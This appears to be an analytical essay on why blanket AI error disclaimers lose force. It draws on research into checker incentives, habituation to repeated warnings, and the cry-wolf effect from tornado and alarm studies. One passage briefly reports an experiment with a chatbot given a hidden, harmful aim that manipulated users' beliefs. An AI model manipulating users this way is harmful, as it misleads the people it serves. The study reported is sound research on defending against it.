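| Overall error rate | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong | Worth checking if an error costs 1 hour | Worth checking if an error costs 50 hours |
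|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% | Everything | Everything |
| 2% | 14% | 0.45% | Flagged answers | Everything |
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.045% | Nothing | Flagged answers |

The flag is useful only when flagged answers are worth checking and unflagged ones are not. With an hour at stake, this is true at an error rate of 2%. At 20%, even unflagged answers are too risky to accept unchecked, and at 0.2%, even flagged ones are safe enough to accept. With 50 hours at stake, the error rate has to fall much further before the flag becomes useful.

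This flag is eight times as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a right one, so it multiplies the odds of an error by eight, while a blanket warning leaves them unchanged. At an error rate of 0.2% with an hour at stake, the flag would have to multiply the odds by about 22 for flagged answers to be worth checking. It could do that if it still caught 80% of wrong answers but marked fewer than 3.7% of right ones. Real confidence indicators would likewise have to improve as models do, or people would have to use them only for more serious decisions.

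### Lower error rates and total errors

People can get more wrong answers even as the error rate falls, because they use a tool more when it works better. Someone who asked a chatbot five questions a day when 10% of its answers were wrong got a wrong answer every two days on average. If they now ask 60 a day and 2% of the answers are wrong, they get more than one wrong answer a day.

Even a very low error rate produces many errors across a whole population. The New York Times calculated from Google's more than five trillion searches a year that AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That figure seems to assume a summary on every search, and *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) cautions that such totals are hard to determine. But Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT alone had over a billion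 monthly users in June. If each user received one answer a month and one in 1,000 answers was wrong, ChatGPT would still give a million wrong answers a month.

These totals don't affect whether a particular check is worthwhile. If a mistake would waste an hour and 2% of answers are wrong, a two-minute check is a poor use of time however many questions someone asks. Totals matter more to an organization that bears all the losses, such as a hospital or a search company, because the combined losses can justify an improvement to the whole system that would be too expensive for any one answer.

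A larger volume of work can also cause reviewers to miss a larger share of errors. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) expresses the number of errors that get past reviewers as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of items to review, p is the error rate, and d is the share of errors caught. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 documents, of which 4% contain an error, and catches 80% of the errors. Eight get through. If better AI cuts the error rate to 1% but brings in 5,000 documents, the hurried team may catch only 40% of the errors, and 30 would get through.

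Naito's argument is theoretical, though the pressure it describes on institutions that must review whatever people send them, such as courts and patent offices, is real. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito also cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid on average.

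Longer tasks can also cancel out an improvement, because each step is another chance to fail. A model that fails at 1% of steps and can't recover from a mistake fails about 10% of ten-step tasks. If a better model fails at 0.2% of steps but people give it hundred-step tasks, it fails about 18% of them.

Repeating an easy task also gives a model more chances to fail. Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests models repeatedly on easy questions. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on just over 92% of question families. The top twelve models were each right at least once on 99.3% or more. Far fewer than 8% of individual answers could have been wrong, since one wrong answer in many attempts counts as a failure. But someone who has a chatbot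 do the same tax calculation every month can't assume that this month's answer is right because last month's was.

### Paying people to check

At work, the person who checks an answer often doesn't bear the loss from an error. An employer might lose 50 hours of work to a mistake, while the employee who missed it loses nothing. A company policy to check every response doesn't change this, especially if nobody can see whether the employee checked.

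*The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, shows that the problem grows as AI improves. The pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as errors become rare, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose an employer pays a bonus for every correct answer. The employee has a reason to check only if the bonus, in minutes of pay, is more than c / (p × d), where c is the minutes a check takes, p is the error rate and d is the share of errors the check finds. For a two-minute check that finds 80% of errors, the bonus must be worth more than 12.5 minutes of pay at an error rate of 20%, 125 minutes at 2% and 1,250 minutes at 0.2%. When errors are rare, the employer has to pay this bonus for nearly every answer, even if nobody checks.

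The check may still be worth doing. If an error would lose the employer 3,000 minutes, a check at an error rate of 0.2% takes 2 minutes and saves 4.8 on average. But the bonus needed to ensure the check gets done costs the employer more than 600 times as much as the work itself. The price of motivating people to check "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better", Cachon said in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational firm may delay adopting advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

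Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The employer can't observe effort, and pay depends only on which answers turn out to be correct.
- Each extra bit of effort costs the worker at least as much as the last and catches no more errors, though full effort catches them all.
- The worker knows the AI's error rate and the pay rule, and chooses whatever effort is best for them.
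- Pay can't be negative, so the employer can't fine anyone.

If pay rises by a fixed amount with each correct answer and the worker is indifferent to risk, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Random spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy and comparisons with other workers also require payments that grow without limit as p approaches zero.

For these more elaborate rules, however, the minimum payment that Yin and colleagues derive can grow very slowly. With a risk-neutral worker, it rises with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.02%, 1/p grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only about doubles. An employer could probably afford that increase, but the theorem sets only a lower limit and doesn't show that any pay rule reaches it.

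The ban on fines also matters a great deal. A fine of 1,250 minutes' pay for each missed error would make checking worthwhile at an error rate of 0.2%, and employees who checked would seldom have to pay it. Few employers could impose such a fine, but the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit can have a similar effect. De Chiara, Manna and Singh find in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that making the operators of AI systems liable for harm can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor those systems. The best liability rule may also change as the technology develops.

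Yin and colleagues' remedy is for the employer to plant wrong AI answers in a small share of tasks and pay the worker a bonus for each one corrected. If 5% of answers contain planted errors and a two-minute check finds 80% of them, a bonus worth 50 minutes' pay is just enough to compensate the worker for checking. The bonus averages 2 minutes' pay per answer checked, however rare the AI's own errors become.

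The planted errors have to look like real ones, or workers will learn to spot them without checking anything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing genuine mistakes that people corrected in the past. In their experiments, the method cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 70% to 80%, but they simulated the workers' effort using the model's assumptions, and real workers might respond differently. If an employer can observe checking directly, Huang and colleagues' model suggests the simpler solution of rewarding the checking itself.

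Better AI can even make the finished work worse. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers compare the effort that AI saves them with their own loss from errors, which is usually smaller than the employer's. Their illustrative values imply that a fast worker who gets 75% of tasks right, but is poor at spotting AI errors, will work unaided when the AI gets 65% right. Once the AI reaches 70%, the worker gives it every task without checking the results, and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) finds that output can also fall when an AI becomes more helpful but fails just as often, because workers put in less effort and are worse off when it does fail.

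Some evidence suggests that people behave as these models predict. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, those given lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically, according to Harvard D3. That shows more independent effort, but not necessarily better hiring.

Holstein and colleagues tested how people respond to payments for independent work. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with suggestions from an AI. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus another 3p for any image they chose to solve themselves and got right. The third also earned 3p and could get a 6p bonus for solving an image themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

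The bonus on every image worked much like a blanket warning, since it discouraged people from accepting the AI's answer whatever that answer was. The share of suggestions they accepted outright fell from 51% to 13%, but their accuracy did not improve (63.2%, versus 64.3% without a bonus). Many chose to solve an image themselves and then entered the AI's answer. Some had presumably reached the same answer on their own, but others said they had done it for the money.

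The targeted bonus raised accuracy to 65.3%. Holstein and colleagues report that both differences from the first group are statistically significant, but groups of 60 people are too small to establish gaps of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The targeted bonus looked more useful on images where people tend to do better than the AI, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. It also made people reject more suggestions on images where the AI tends to do better.

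Bastani and Cachon recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time on every kind of task, and each uncaught error loses an hour. Without checking, errors lose an average of 1.2 minutes per answer, but checking would take more time than it saves. Now suppose another AI is also wrong 2% of the time overall, but all its errors fall in one known tenth of the tasks, where it is wrong 20% of the time. Checking only those tasks would cut the average loss, including the time spent checking, to 0.44 minutes per answer. The bonus needed to motivate each check would also fall from 125 minutes' pay to 12.5.

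## How repeated warnings stop being noticed

A warning does nothing once people stop noticing it, even if it is worth heeding. Attention to a repeated warning fades through habituation, just as someone who moves in beside a railway soon stops hearing the trains. Habituation doesn't depend on false alarms, so it can weaken blanket AI warnings whether or not models improve.

### How habituation works

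*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that people form a mental model of something the first time they see it. When something similar appears later, the brain automatically compares it with the model. If the two match, people pay less attention and rely on memory instead. This drop in response, called habituation, is a form of learning. People partly forget what they have learned, so some of the response returns after a break. A change in the stimulus can also bring it back.

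People may also disregard a warning because of the cry-wolf effect, or because they notice and believe it but reasonably decide not to follow it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a dinner idea has little reason to check the answer, and a brighter warning shouldn't change their mind.

Better models could speed up habituation if people use chatbots more and so see the warning more often. A strong, unrelated stimulus can revive a response that has faded, so a bad experience with a chatbot might make someone notice the warning again. Models that make fewer errors would cause fewer of these experiences. There is no direct evidence of either effect from AI warnings.

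Habituation can also carry over to similar stimuli. Someone used to ChatGPT's footer may overlook Gemini's on their first day using it. More seriously, they may overlook a specific warning about a dangerous answer if it looks like the general one.

### Where repetition does its damage

A warning works only if people notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it. Habituation mainly affects the first step. In one experiment that Vance and colleagues review, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% immediately recognised that its text had changed. People can stop noticing a warning even if they still understand and believe it. A chatbot user may know that AI makes mistakes, as most Americans in Kelley and colleagues' survey did, but overlook the footer when a reminder would be useful.

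Repetition can also affect the last stage by creating a habit. In another study in the same review, people responded to new security warnings the way they remembered responding to earlier ones, even when the risk was different. But paying less attention to a warning does not always mean being less careful. Someone in the habit of checking medicine doses will keep checking them without reading the footer.

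People usually notice an AI label the first time they see it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of the people who saw a label before a single chat remembered it, but 29.5% of a group that saw no label also reported seeing one. These people may have guessed or remembered labels from other chatbots. Asking people whether they remember a label is therefore a poor way to measure whether they still notice a familiar warning.

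Todkar reports evidence of "banner blindness" because people rated the influence of a disclaimer at the top of AI paragraphs at 3.11 out of 5, compared with 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. A difference that small is not evidence of habituation, and the study didn't measure whether attention fell as people saw more disclaimers.

### Brain scans and eye tracking

Computer security researchers have measured attention more directly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at repeated security warnings, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that.

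Vance and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, then followed 15 people for five days. Each day, participants lay in a scanner and looked at 260 images of warnings and ordinary software for three seconds each. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same, and each appeared four times a day. Another 20 changed each time, gaining a symbol, a red background or one of two animations. The researchers also added new software images every day to distinguish habituation from tiredness.

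An eye tracker counted fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes take in detail. The average fell 19%, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, and more than half of the drop came by the second day. Within each day, the count fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or roughly 0.76 between the first and fourth viewings. A night without warnings restored an average of 0.37, about half of the day's loss, but by the fifth day the brain scans showed no significant recovery.

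Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in attention but didn't stop it. The researchers' estimates imply that when the warning kept changing, the number of eye fixations on it fell about a third more slowly within a day and about a fifth more slowly over the week. Attention recovered no better overnight than it did with an unchanging warning.

These figures are imprecise because the experiment had only 15 participants. They saw hundreds of images of warnings and software in half an hour, which few people ordinarily do, and nothing bad could happen to them if they ignored a warning. The experiment shows that attention to repeated warnings declines over several days, but not whether people then take more risks.

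### A three-week test on people's own phones

Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Every weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data.

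Both groups of students rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, students who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those who saw changing designs rejected 76%. Rejections fell even though students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

None of the apps did any harm, so some students may have stopped believing the warnings. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the apps were equally harmless for both groups, so disbelief alone can't easily explain the difference between the groups. The brain and eye measurements also support habituation. But disbelief or boredom with the task could explain part of the decline within each group. A new design might also have made the warning more believable, if students took it for a different kind of alert.

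The results also suggest that a break from warnings helps. After a day or more without them, students had about 2.2 times the odds of rejecting a risky app, though this estimate was only just significant on a one-sided test. People who use a chatbot every day get no such break if its warning is a permanent footer.

Someone who gets 20 chatbot answers a day, each with a warning in the footer, would see more warnings in four days than the students' average total of 71. A footer is probably also easier to ignore, because the students had to respond to each warning before they could continue, while a footer stays at the edge of the screen and requires no response.

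The remedy is also poorly suited to blanket AI warnings. The warnings shown to both groups of students listed different permissions for different apps, so a student who stopped reading could miss important information. A blanket AI warning has the same wording every time. Redesigning it every few days might make people look again, but they would learn nothing more about which answers to check. The redesign would help only if a reminder alone is enough to make people check, and there is little sign of that in the experiments on disclaimers.

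### Browser warnings that people heeded

People don't ignore all familiar warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed 25.4 million browser warnings that people encountered during ordinary use of Chrome and Firefox. These warnings filled the page, and users had to leave or deliberately click through. The share that they clicked through varied about tenfold:

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
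|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing, in which a fake site steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| A secure connection that the browser couldn't verify | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Warnings about malicious software and phishing were nearly always correct, while connection warnings often came from harmless sites that were badly configured. A sensible response to risk therefore explains the pattern at least as well as habituation does. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues likewise found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that people consistently heeded Chrome's malware warnings about sites they had not visited before.

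Akhawe and Felt did find signs of what they call warning fatigue. Chrome's most common connection warning, which made up 56% of such warnings, appeared when a site's proof of identity came from an issuer the browser did not trust. People clicked through it 81.8% of the time, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. When the proof of identity had expired, which accounted for 17.6% of the warnings, they clicked through 57.4% of the time and took longer to decide.

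But frequency may not be the cause. An expired certificate can surprise users of a site that worked the day before, whereas a certificate from an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit. Chrome also did not save users' earlier decisions, so someone who returned daily to a harmless site had to click through each time. Akhawe and Felt counted warnings and did not follow individuals, so they could not show that the same person paid less attention after seeing more warnings.

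In their data, Chrome named the specific problem in the main text of its warning, and people's responses depended on the problem. Firefox put the details in a second window, after people had already started to click through, and about 80% to 88% went ahead whatever the problem was. People clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of the connection warnings. AI companies' help pages about their models' weaknesses may reach similarly few users.

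A chatbot's footer is also much less intrusive than any of these warnings. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier experiment in which 60 people faced simulated phishing attacks. The attacks fooled 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw its active warning and nobody who saw Firefox's active warning. Active warnings, which interrupt people, evidently help, but an interruption before every AI answer would be intolerable, and people would soon learn to dismiss it.

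### California's Proposition 65 labels

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, may be the nearest legal equivalent to a warning on everything. Businesses with ten or more employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to significant amounts of any of roughly 900 chemicals the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. Private groups can sue businesses that fail to warn, and an unnecessary label costs almost nothing, so many businesses add one to be safe. Californians see the warnings on furniture, tools and food, and in car parks and hotels.

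The original wording typically said only that a product contained a chemical "known to the State of California to cause cancer". In August 2018, the state introduced a new standard label with a yellow warning triangle, the name of at least one chemical and a web address for more information. It also allowed a short version that named no chemical, and many businesses adopted it, even on products with room for the full text. Rules that took effect in January 2025 require the short version to name a chemical too, but businesses have until 2028 to switch.

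The triangle could help people notice the label, and the chemical's name could help them understand it. But neither reduces the number of labels, and a triangle that appears everywhere soon becomes as familiar as the text it replaced. The label still doesn't show shoppers how large the risk is. The website could, but the figures for Chrome's help button suggest that few people will look it up.

People often cite California's Proposition 65 labels as warnings that shoppers stop noticing, but this reputation seems to rest more on how common the labels are than on measurements of attention. Shoppers who ignore a label may have stopped seeing it, or they may have read it and decided that a trace of a chemical in a lamp cord isn't worth worrying about. Sales figures would look the same either way. To show habituation, researchers would have to measure the same shoppers' attention as they encountered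 more labels.

The law can work even if shoppers ignore the label, because a manufacturer can avoid the label by removing the chemical. In 2012, Coca-Cola and PepsiCo changed the caramel colouring in their colas rather than risk having to print a cancer warning. A blanket AI warning creates no such incentive, since a company that halves its model's error rate still displays the same warning.

### Measuring the effect of repeated exposure

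No published study appears to have tracked how people respond to the same AI disclaimer over weeks or months. Most disclaimer experiments, such as Ibrahim and colleagues' test of warning banners, took place in a single session, so they could not show how responses change after people have seen a warning many times.

A warning that works in one session may not keep working. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim for advice. When an interface pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation, people's beliefs moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards that aim, compared with 15.3 points without the interface. Smith and colleagues say future work should test whether this protection weakens with repeated exposure.

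Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a way to measure such changes. They are mainly interested in doctors who receive recommendations from software, but the same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose researchers compare four groups in the eighth week of a trial and count how many of a chatbot's errors each group catches:

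| Experience of the warning | Errors caught in week 8 (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Never saw it | 40% |
| Saw it for the first time in week 8 | 50% |
| Saw it from week 1 onwards | 44% |
| Saw it for seven weeks, then lost it | 43% |

The immediate effect is the difference between people seeing the warning for the first time and people who have never seen it, here a gain of 10 percentage points. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and first-time viewers, here a loss of 6 points. The overall effect is the sum of the two, a gain of 4 points. A one-session experiment would find only the 10-point gain. A long trial that compared only people who always saw the warning with people who never did would find the 4-point gain, but wouldn't show whether the warning was weak from the start or had been strong and worn off.

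In this example, people who stopped seeing the warning still catch 3 points more errors than people who never saw it, so most of the remaining benefit comes from a lasting habit, and continuing to show the warning adds little. Wang and Baiocchi call this lasting improvement the skilling effect. With software that gives advice, they worry more about the opposite effect, where people become worse at a task after relying on help.

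Wang and Baiocchi would estimate all these effects by assigning some people to have the software's help throughout, others never to have it, and the rest to start or stop at different times. A simpler design would switch the help on or off at random for each decision, but earlier exposure would then affect the decisions made without it. In a trial of warnings, someone who saw a warning on Monday might still be more careful on Tuesday with an answer that had none, which would make the warning look less effective than it was.

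In simulations where participants gradually came to rely too much on the software, the more elaborate design estimated the overall effect more accurately than the simpler one only when the sample was large enough. It needed at least 175 participants when past exposure mattered a lot, and about 3,700 when it mattered little. A popular chatbot has far more users than either number.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use. They use "habituation effect" more broadly than psychologists do, to mean any change caused by repeated exposure, including growing overreliance or irritation. A loss of 6 points would not prove that people had stopped noticing the warning. Researchers would need eye tracking or interviews to find out why the loss happened.

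Wang and Baiocchi's formal results assume software that makes a single recommendation and stays the same throughout the trial, which excludes chatbots. A fixed notice below a chatbot fits those assumptions better than the chatbot does. Researchers would compare groups in the same week, so a model update would affect everyone at once. For legal reasons, a company might refuse to remove its notice for any group, but it could still vary how prominent the notice is and when each group sees the more prominent version. It could then record whether people open the sources or ask the chatbot to check its answer.

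## How false alarms cost a warning its credibility

People can notice a warning every time it appears and still stop believing it. In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy repeatedly and falsely shouts that a wolf is attacking his flock. When a wolf does come, the farmers ignore him and it eats the sheep. Psychologists usually trace the term "cry-wolf effect" to Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. They use it for both loss of belief and loss of compliance after false alarms.

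More reliable AI models could weaken blanket warnings, but how much depends partly on how strongly false alarms reduce a warning's credibility. The best evidence, from weather warnings and industrial alarms, is mixed.

### An experiment with icy roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the effect in an experiment. They analysed the choices of 354 psychology students at the University of Washington, who each played the role of a company responsible for keeping a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 simulated nights, the students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. On average, salting was worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

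Most students also got advice from a computer program, which recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a certain level. That level differed between groups. A program that recommended salting at a 10% chance gave many false alarms but missed no freezing nights. One that waited for a 40% chance gave far fewer false alarms but missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the same experiment, gives the results for each group:

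| Program recommended salting at | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score | Expected cost of students' choices, per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 | $1,056 |
| 20% chance | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 | $1,019 |
| 30% chance | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 | $1,012 |
| 40% chance | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 | $1,020 |

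The compliance score compares the students' choices with those of a control group that got no advice. A score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence.

The 20% program gave the best advice. The 10% program gave nine more false alarms, and students who used it trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less and made costlier decisions. The effect was moderate. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn's conclusion that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people don't heed weather warnings.

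Disbelief may not explain all of the extra cost. The 10% program's additional recommendations came on nights when salting was not worth the money, so students who obeyed them also lost a little. Even so, always following that program would have had an expected cost of about $963 a night, less than the students' own choices cost them.

Reducing false alarms below the 64% level did not significantly help. Among students who saw only the advice, those with the 30% and 20% programs did not differ significantly in trust, compliance or cost. Students with the 40% program reported the most trust, but their choices matched the advice no more often than the control group's did. They may have liked how seldom the program gave a false alarm but learned not to depend on it because it missed so many freezing nights.

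Adding the probability of freezing to the advice helped more. With the 20% program, it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. Trust also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = .09). One possible reason is that a mild night makes a plain recommendation look wrong but is consistent with a 30% chance of freezing.

The experiment covered only false alarm ratios between 53% and 68%. Advice to salt every night, the nearest equivalent of a blanket warning, would have had a ratio of 70%, because 42 of the 60 nights stayed above freezing. If 2% of an AI's answers are wrong, a blanket warning has a ratio of 98%, and the experiment can't show how people respond to a ratio that high. They might soon ignore the warning. In an earlier version of the task, where nearly 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms,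 students followed the advice for an average of only three nights before abandoning it.

### Conflicting evidence from tornadoes

Tornado warnings provide a test outside the laboratory. About three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, they killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The pattern held whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio.

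Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone took shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by phone about what they had done during 17 storms or storm warnings between 2008 and 2010, in most cases within a few weeks of the event. People were less likely to have protected themselves in counties where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. The study's estimates imply that when that share was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of taking any action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

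Yet these people did not seem to know how often their local warnings were false. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although in most of the areas more than half of the warnings were false. Their ratings also did not predict whether they took action. These findings fit poorly with the usual account of the cry-wolf effect, in which people notice false alarms, lose faith and stop responding. Trainor and colleagues suggest that false alarms may influence behaviour even in people who misjudge how common they are.

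Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no sign that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado alerts. They ran four online surveys of about 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 39 on average, while the actual share of alerts that were false alarms in their counties averaged about 87%. The actual share predicted neither this rating nor whether people said they had acted on an alert. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report acting.

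The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Deaths depend on much besides how people respond to a warning, and areas with more false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. A regression like Simmons and Sutter's can adjust only for differences researchers have measured. Trainor and colleagues asked people about a storm that had just happened, whereas Lim and colleagues relied on memories that could be much older, and people may misremember what they did.

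In the counties Lim and colleagues studied, false alarm ratios were also bunched near the top of the scale. About 30% of respondents lived where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false, so the surveys provide little information about the difference between a ratio of 40% and one of 70%. But this does not fully explain the conflict. Lim and colleagues' standard errors imply that 10 extra percentage points of false alarms changed the odds of acting by between a 3% fall and a 15% rise in one pair of surveys, and between a 6% fall and a 13% rise in the other. If each extra point has the same effect at every level, both ranges exclude the 18% fall in Trainor and colleagues' data.

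Trainor and colleagues' result is also less certain than it looks. Their respondents lived in only 17 counties, and everyone in a county shared the same false alarm ratio and had just had the same weather. The events ranged from a false alarm in Denver to a violent tornado in Kansas. That difference would affect how many people took shelter, but the analysis did not adjust for storm strength. Only 11% of the households the researchers tried to reach took part. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" in interpreting the result.

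People's beliefs about how accurate warnings are may matter more than the official false alarm ratio. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, people who considered tornado alerts more accurate were more likely to report acting on them. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) examined perceptions of both kinds of error. According to Trainor and colleagues' summary, perceived false alarms and missed tornadoes were linked to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker intention to respond to future warnings. Those intentions concerned hypothetical tornadoes and may not predict what people would do in a real one.

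Lim and colleagues let respondents tick several reasons for not acting on an alert. The most common, with 1,341 ticks, was that they did not believe the storm was a threat, and 868 people said that previous experience suggested they were not in danger. Only 459 said they did not believe the alert was accurate. People can accept that a tornado is possible and still expect it to miss their house, just as they can accept that AI makes mistakes and still expect the answer in front of them to be right.

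### Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence

Researchers who study alarms in cockpits and factories distinguish between compliance, which means responding when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means getting on with other work while it is silent. Someone who leaves the kitchen because the smoke detector is quiet is relying on it, and someone who runs back when it sounds is complying. In research on AI advice, "reliance" usually means acting on an AI's answer.

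In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance, and missed dangers should reduce reliance, because people start watching for danger themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) explain in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* that designers usually worry more about misses, so they set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation. The people who work with these alarms therefore hear many false ones.

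The damage from false alarms may spread further than the theory predicts. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. Some had an alarm that caught all 40 faults but also gave 32 false alarms. Others had one that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the faults. The rest had a perfect alarm or none.

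Students who got false alarms rejected about two-thirds of them, but also 7% of the true alarms. Students whose alarm missed faults accepted every alarm they heard. False alarms also made students rely less on the alarm's silence. While the alarm was silent, students who had experienced false alarms did worse at the joystick task than students with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge even though their alarm never missed a fault. They even distinguished faults from normal readings less well than students who had no alarm. With only about eight students in each group, the size of these effects is uncertain.

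People are less likely to ignore alarms that are often false if they can check them. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes four experiments with 256 people, in which the share of alarms that were true varied from 10% to 90%. When people could not check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most people ignored a significant number of them. Being able to check alarms against other information dramatically reduced this cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort, although giving people another task affected the result.

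When people can't check whether an alarm is true, they often respond to roughly the same share of alarms as they believe to be true. Psychologists call this probability matching. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which most participants did this. Only about 10% took the more rational course of responding to every alarm when 75% were true, or to none when 25% were. If users treated a blanket AI warning this way at an error rate of 2%, they would check about one answer in 50. Because the warning doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, they would catch only about 2% of the errors.

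A blanket warning is like an alarm that never stops sounding. It misses no errors, but it is never silent, so people can't take silence as a sign that an answer is safe. It can influence them only through compliance, meaning that they heed the warning, and compliance is what false alarms damage most directly. If users stop complying, the warning gives them no other guidance.

### Whether a standing caution can be a false alarm

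A tornado warning is a false alarm if no tornado comes, but "AI can make mistakes" is still true when the AI answers correctly, so in this sense a blanket warning cannot be a false alarm. A forecast of a 30% chance of freezing has the same advantage, because a mild night does not contradict it. But the blanket warning lacks the probability that helped the students in LeClerc and Joslyn's study make better decisions.

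A warning that is true may still feel like a false alarm to users, especially if it includes an instruction. Gemini's footer, for example, includes a request to double-check its answers. Someone who does so and finds nothing wrong has used time without any visible benefit. If users see this as a false alarm, the newer notices that include a request to check are more exposed to the cry-wolf effect than the older ones that only described a limitation.

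If a chatbot gets 2% of its answers wrong, people who check randomly chosen answers will find nothing wrong at least 98% of the time. If errors occur independently, about two-thirds of people who carefully check their first 20 answers will find no errors, compared with about 1% at an error rate of 20%. Many new users of a good chatbot therefore won't see for themselves why the warning is there, although early users of an unreliable one could.

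People define false alarms differently. Among Trainor and colleagues' respondents, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning issued without good reason. About 2% said there is no such thing as a false alarm. A chatbot user with the first definition might count every check that finds no error as a false alarm, while one with the second would do so only if the company seemed to have no good reason for the warning.

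Users can also reach this conclusion without checking anything. A family knows by the next morning whether a tornado came, but someone who accepts a wrong date from a chatbot may never find out. Undiscovered errors look like correct answers, so the model seems more reliable than it is. This could weaken belief in the warning among people who never followed it.

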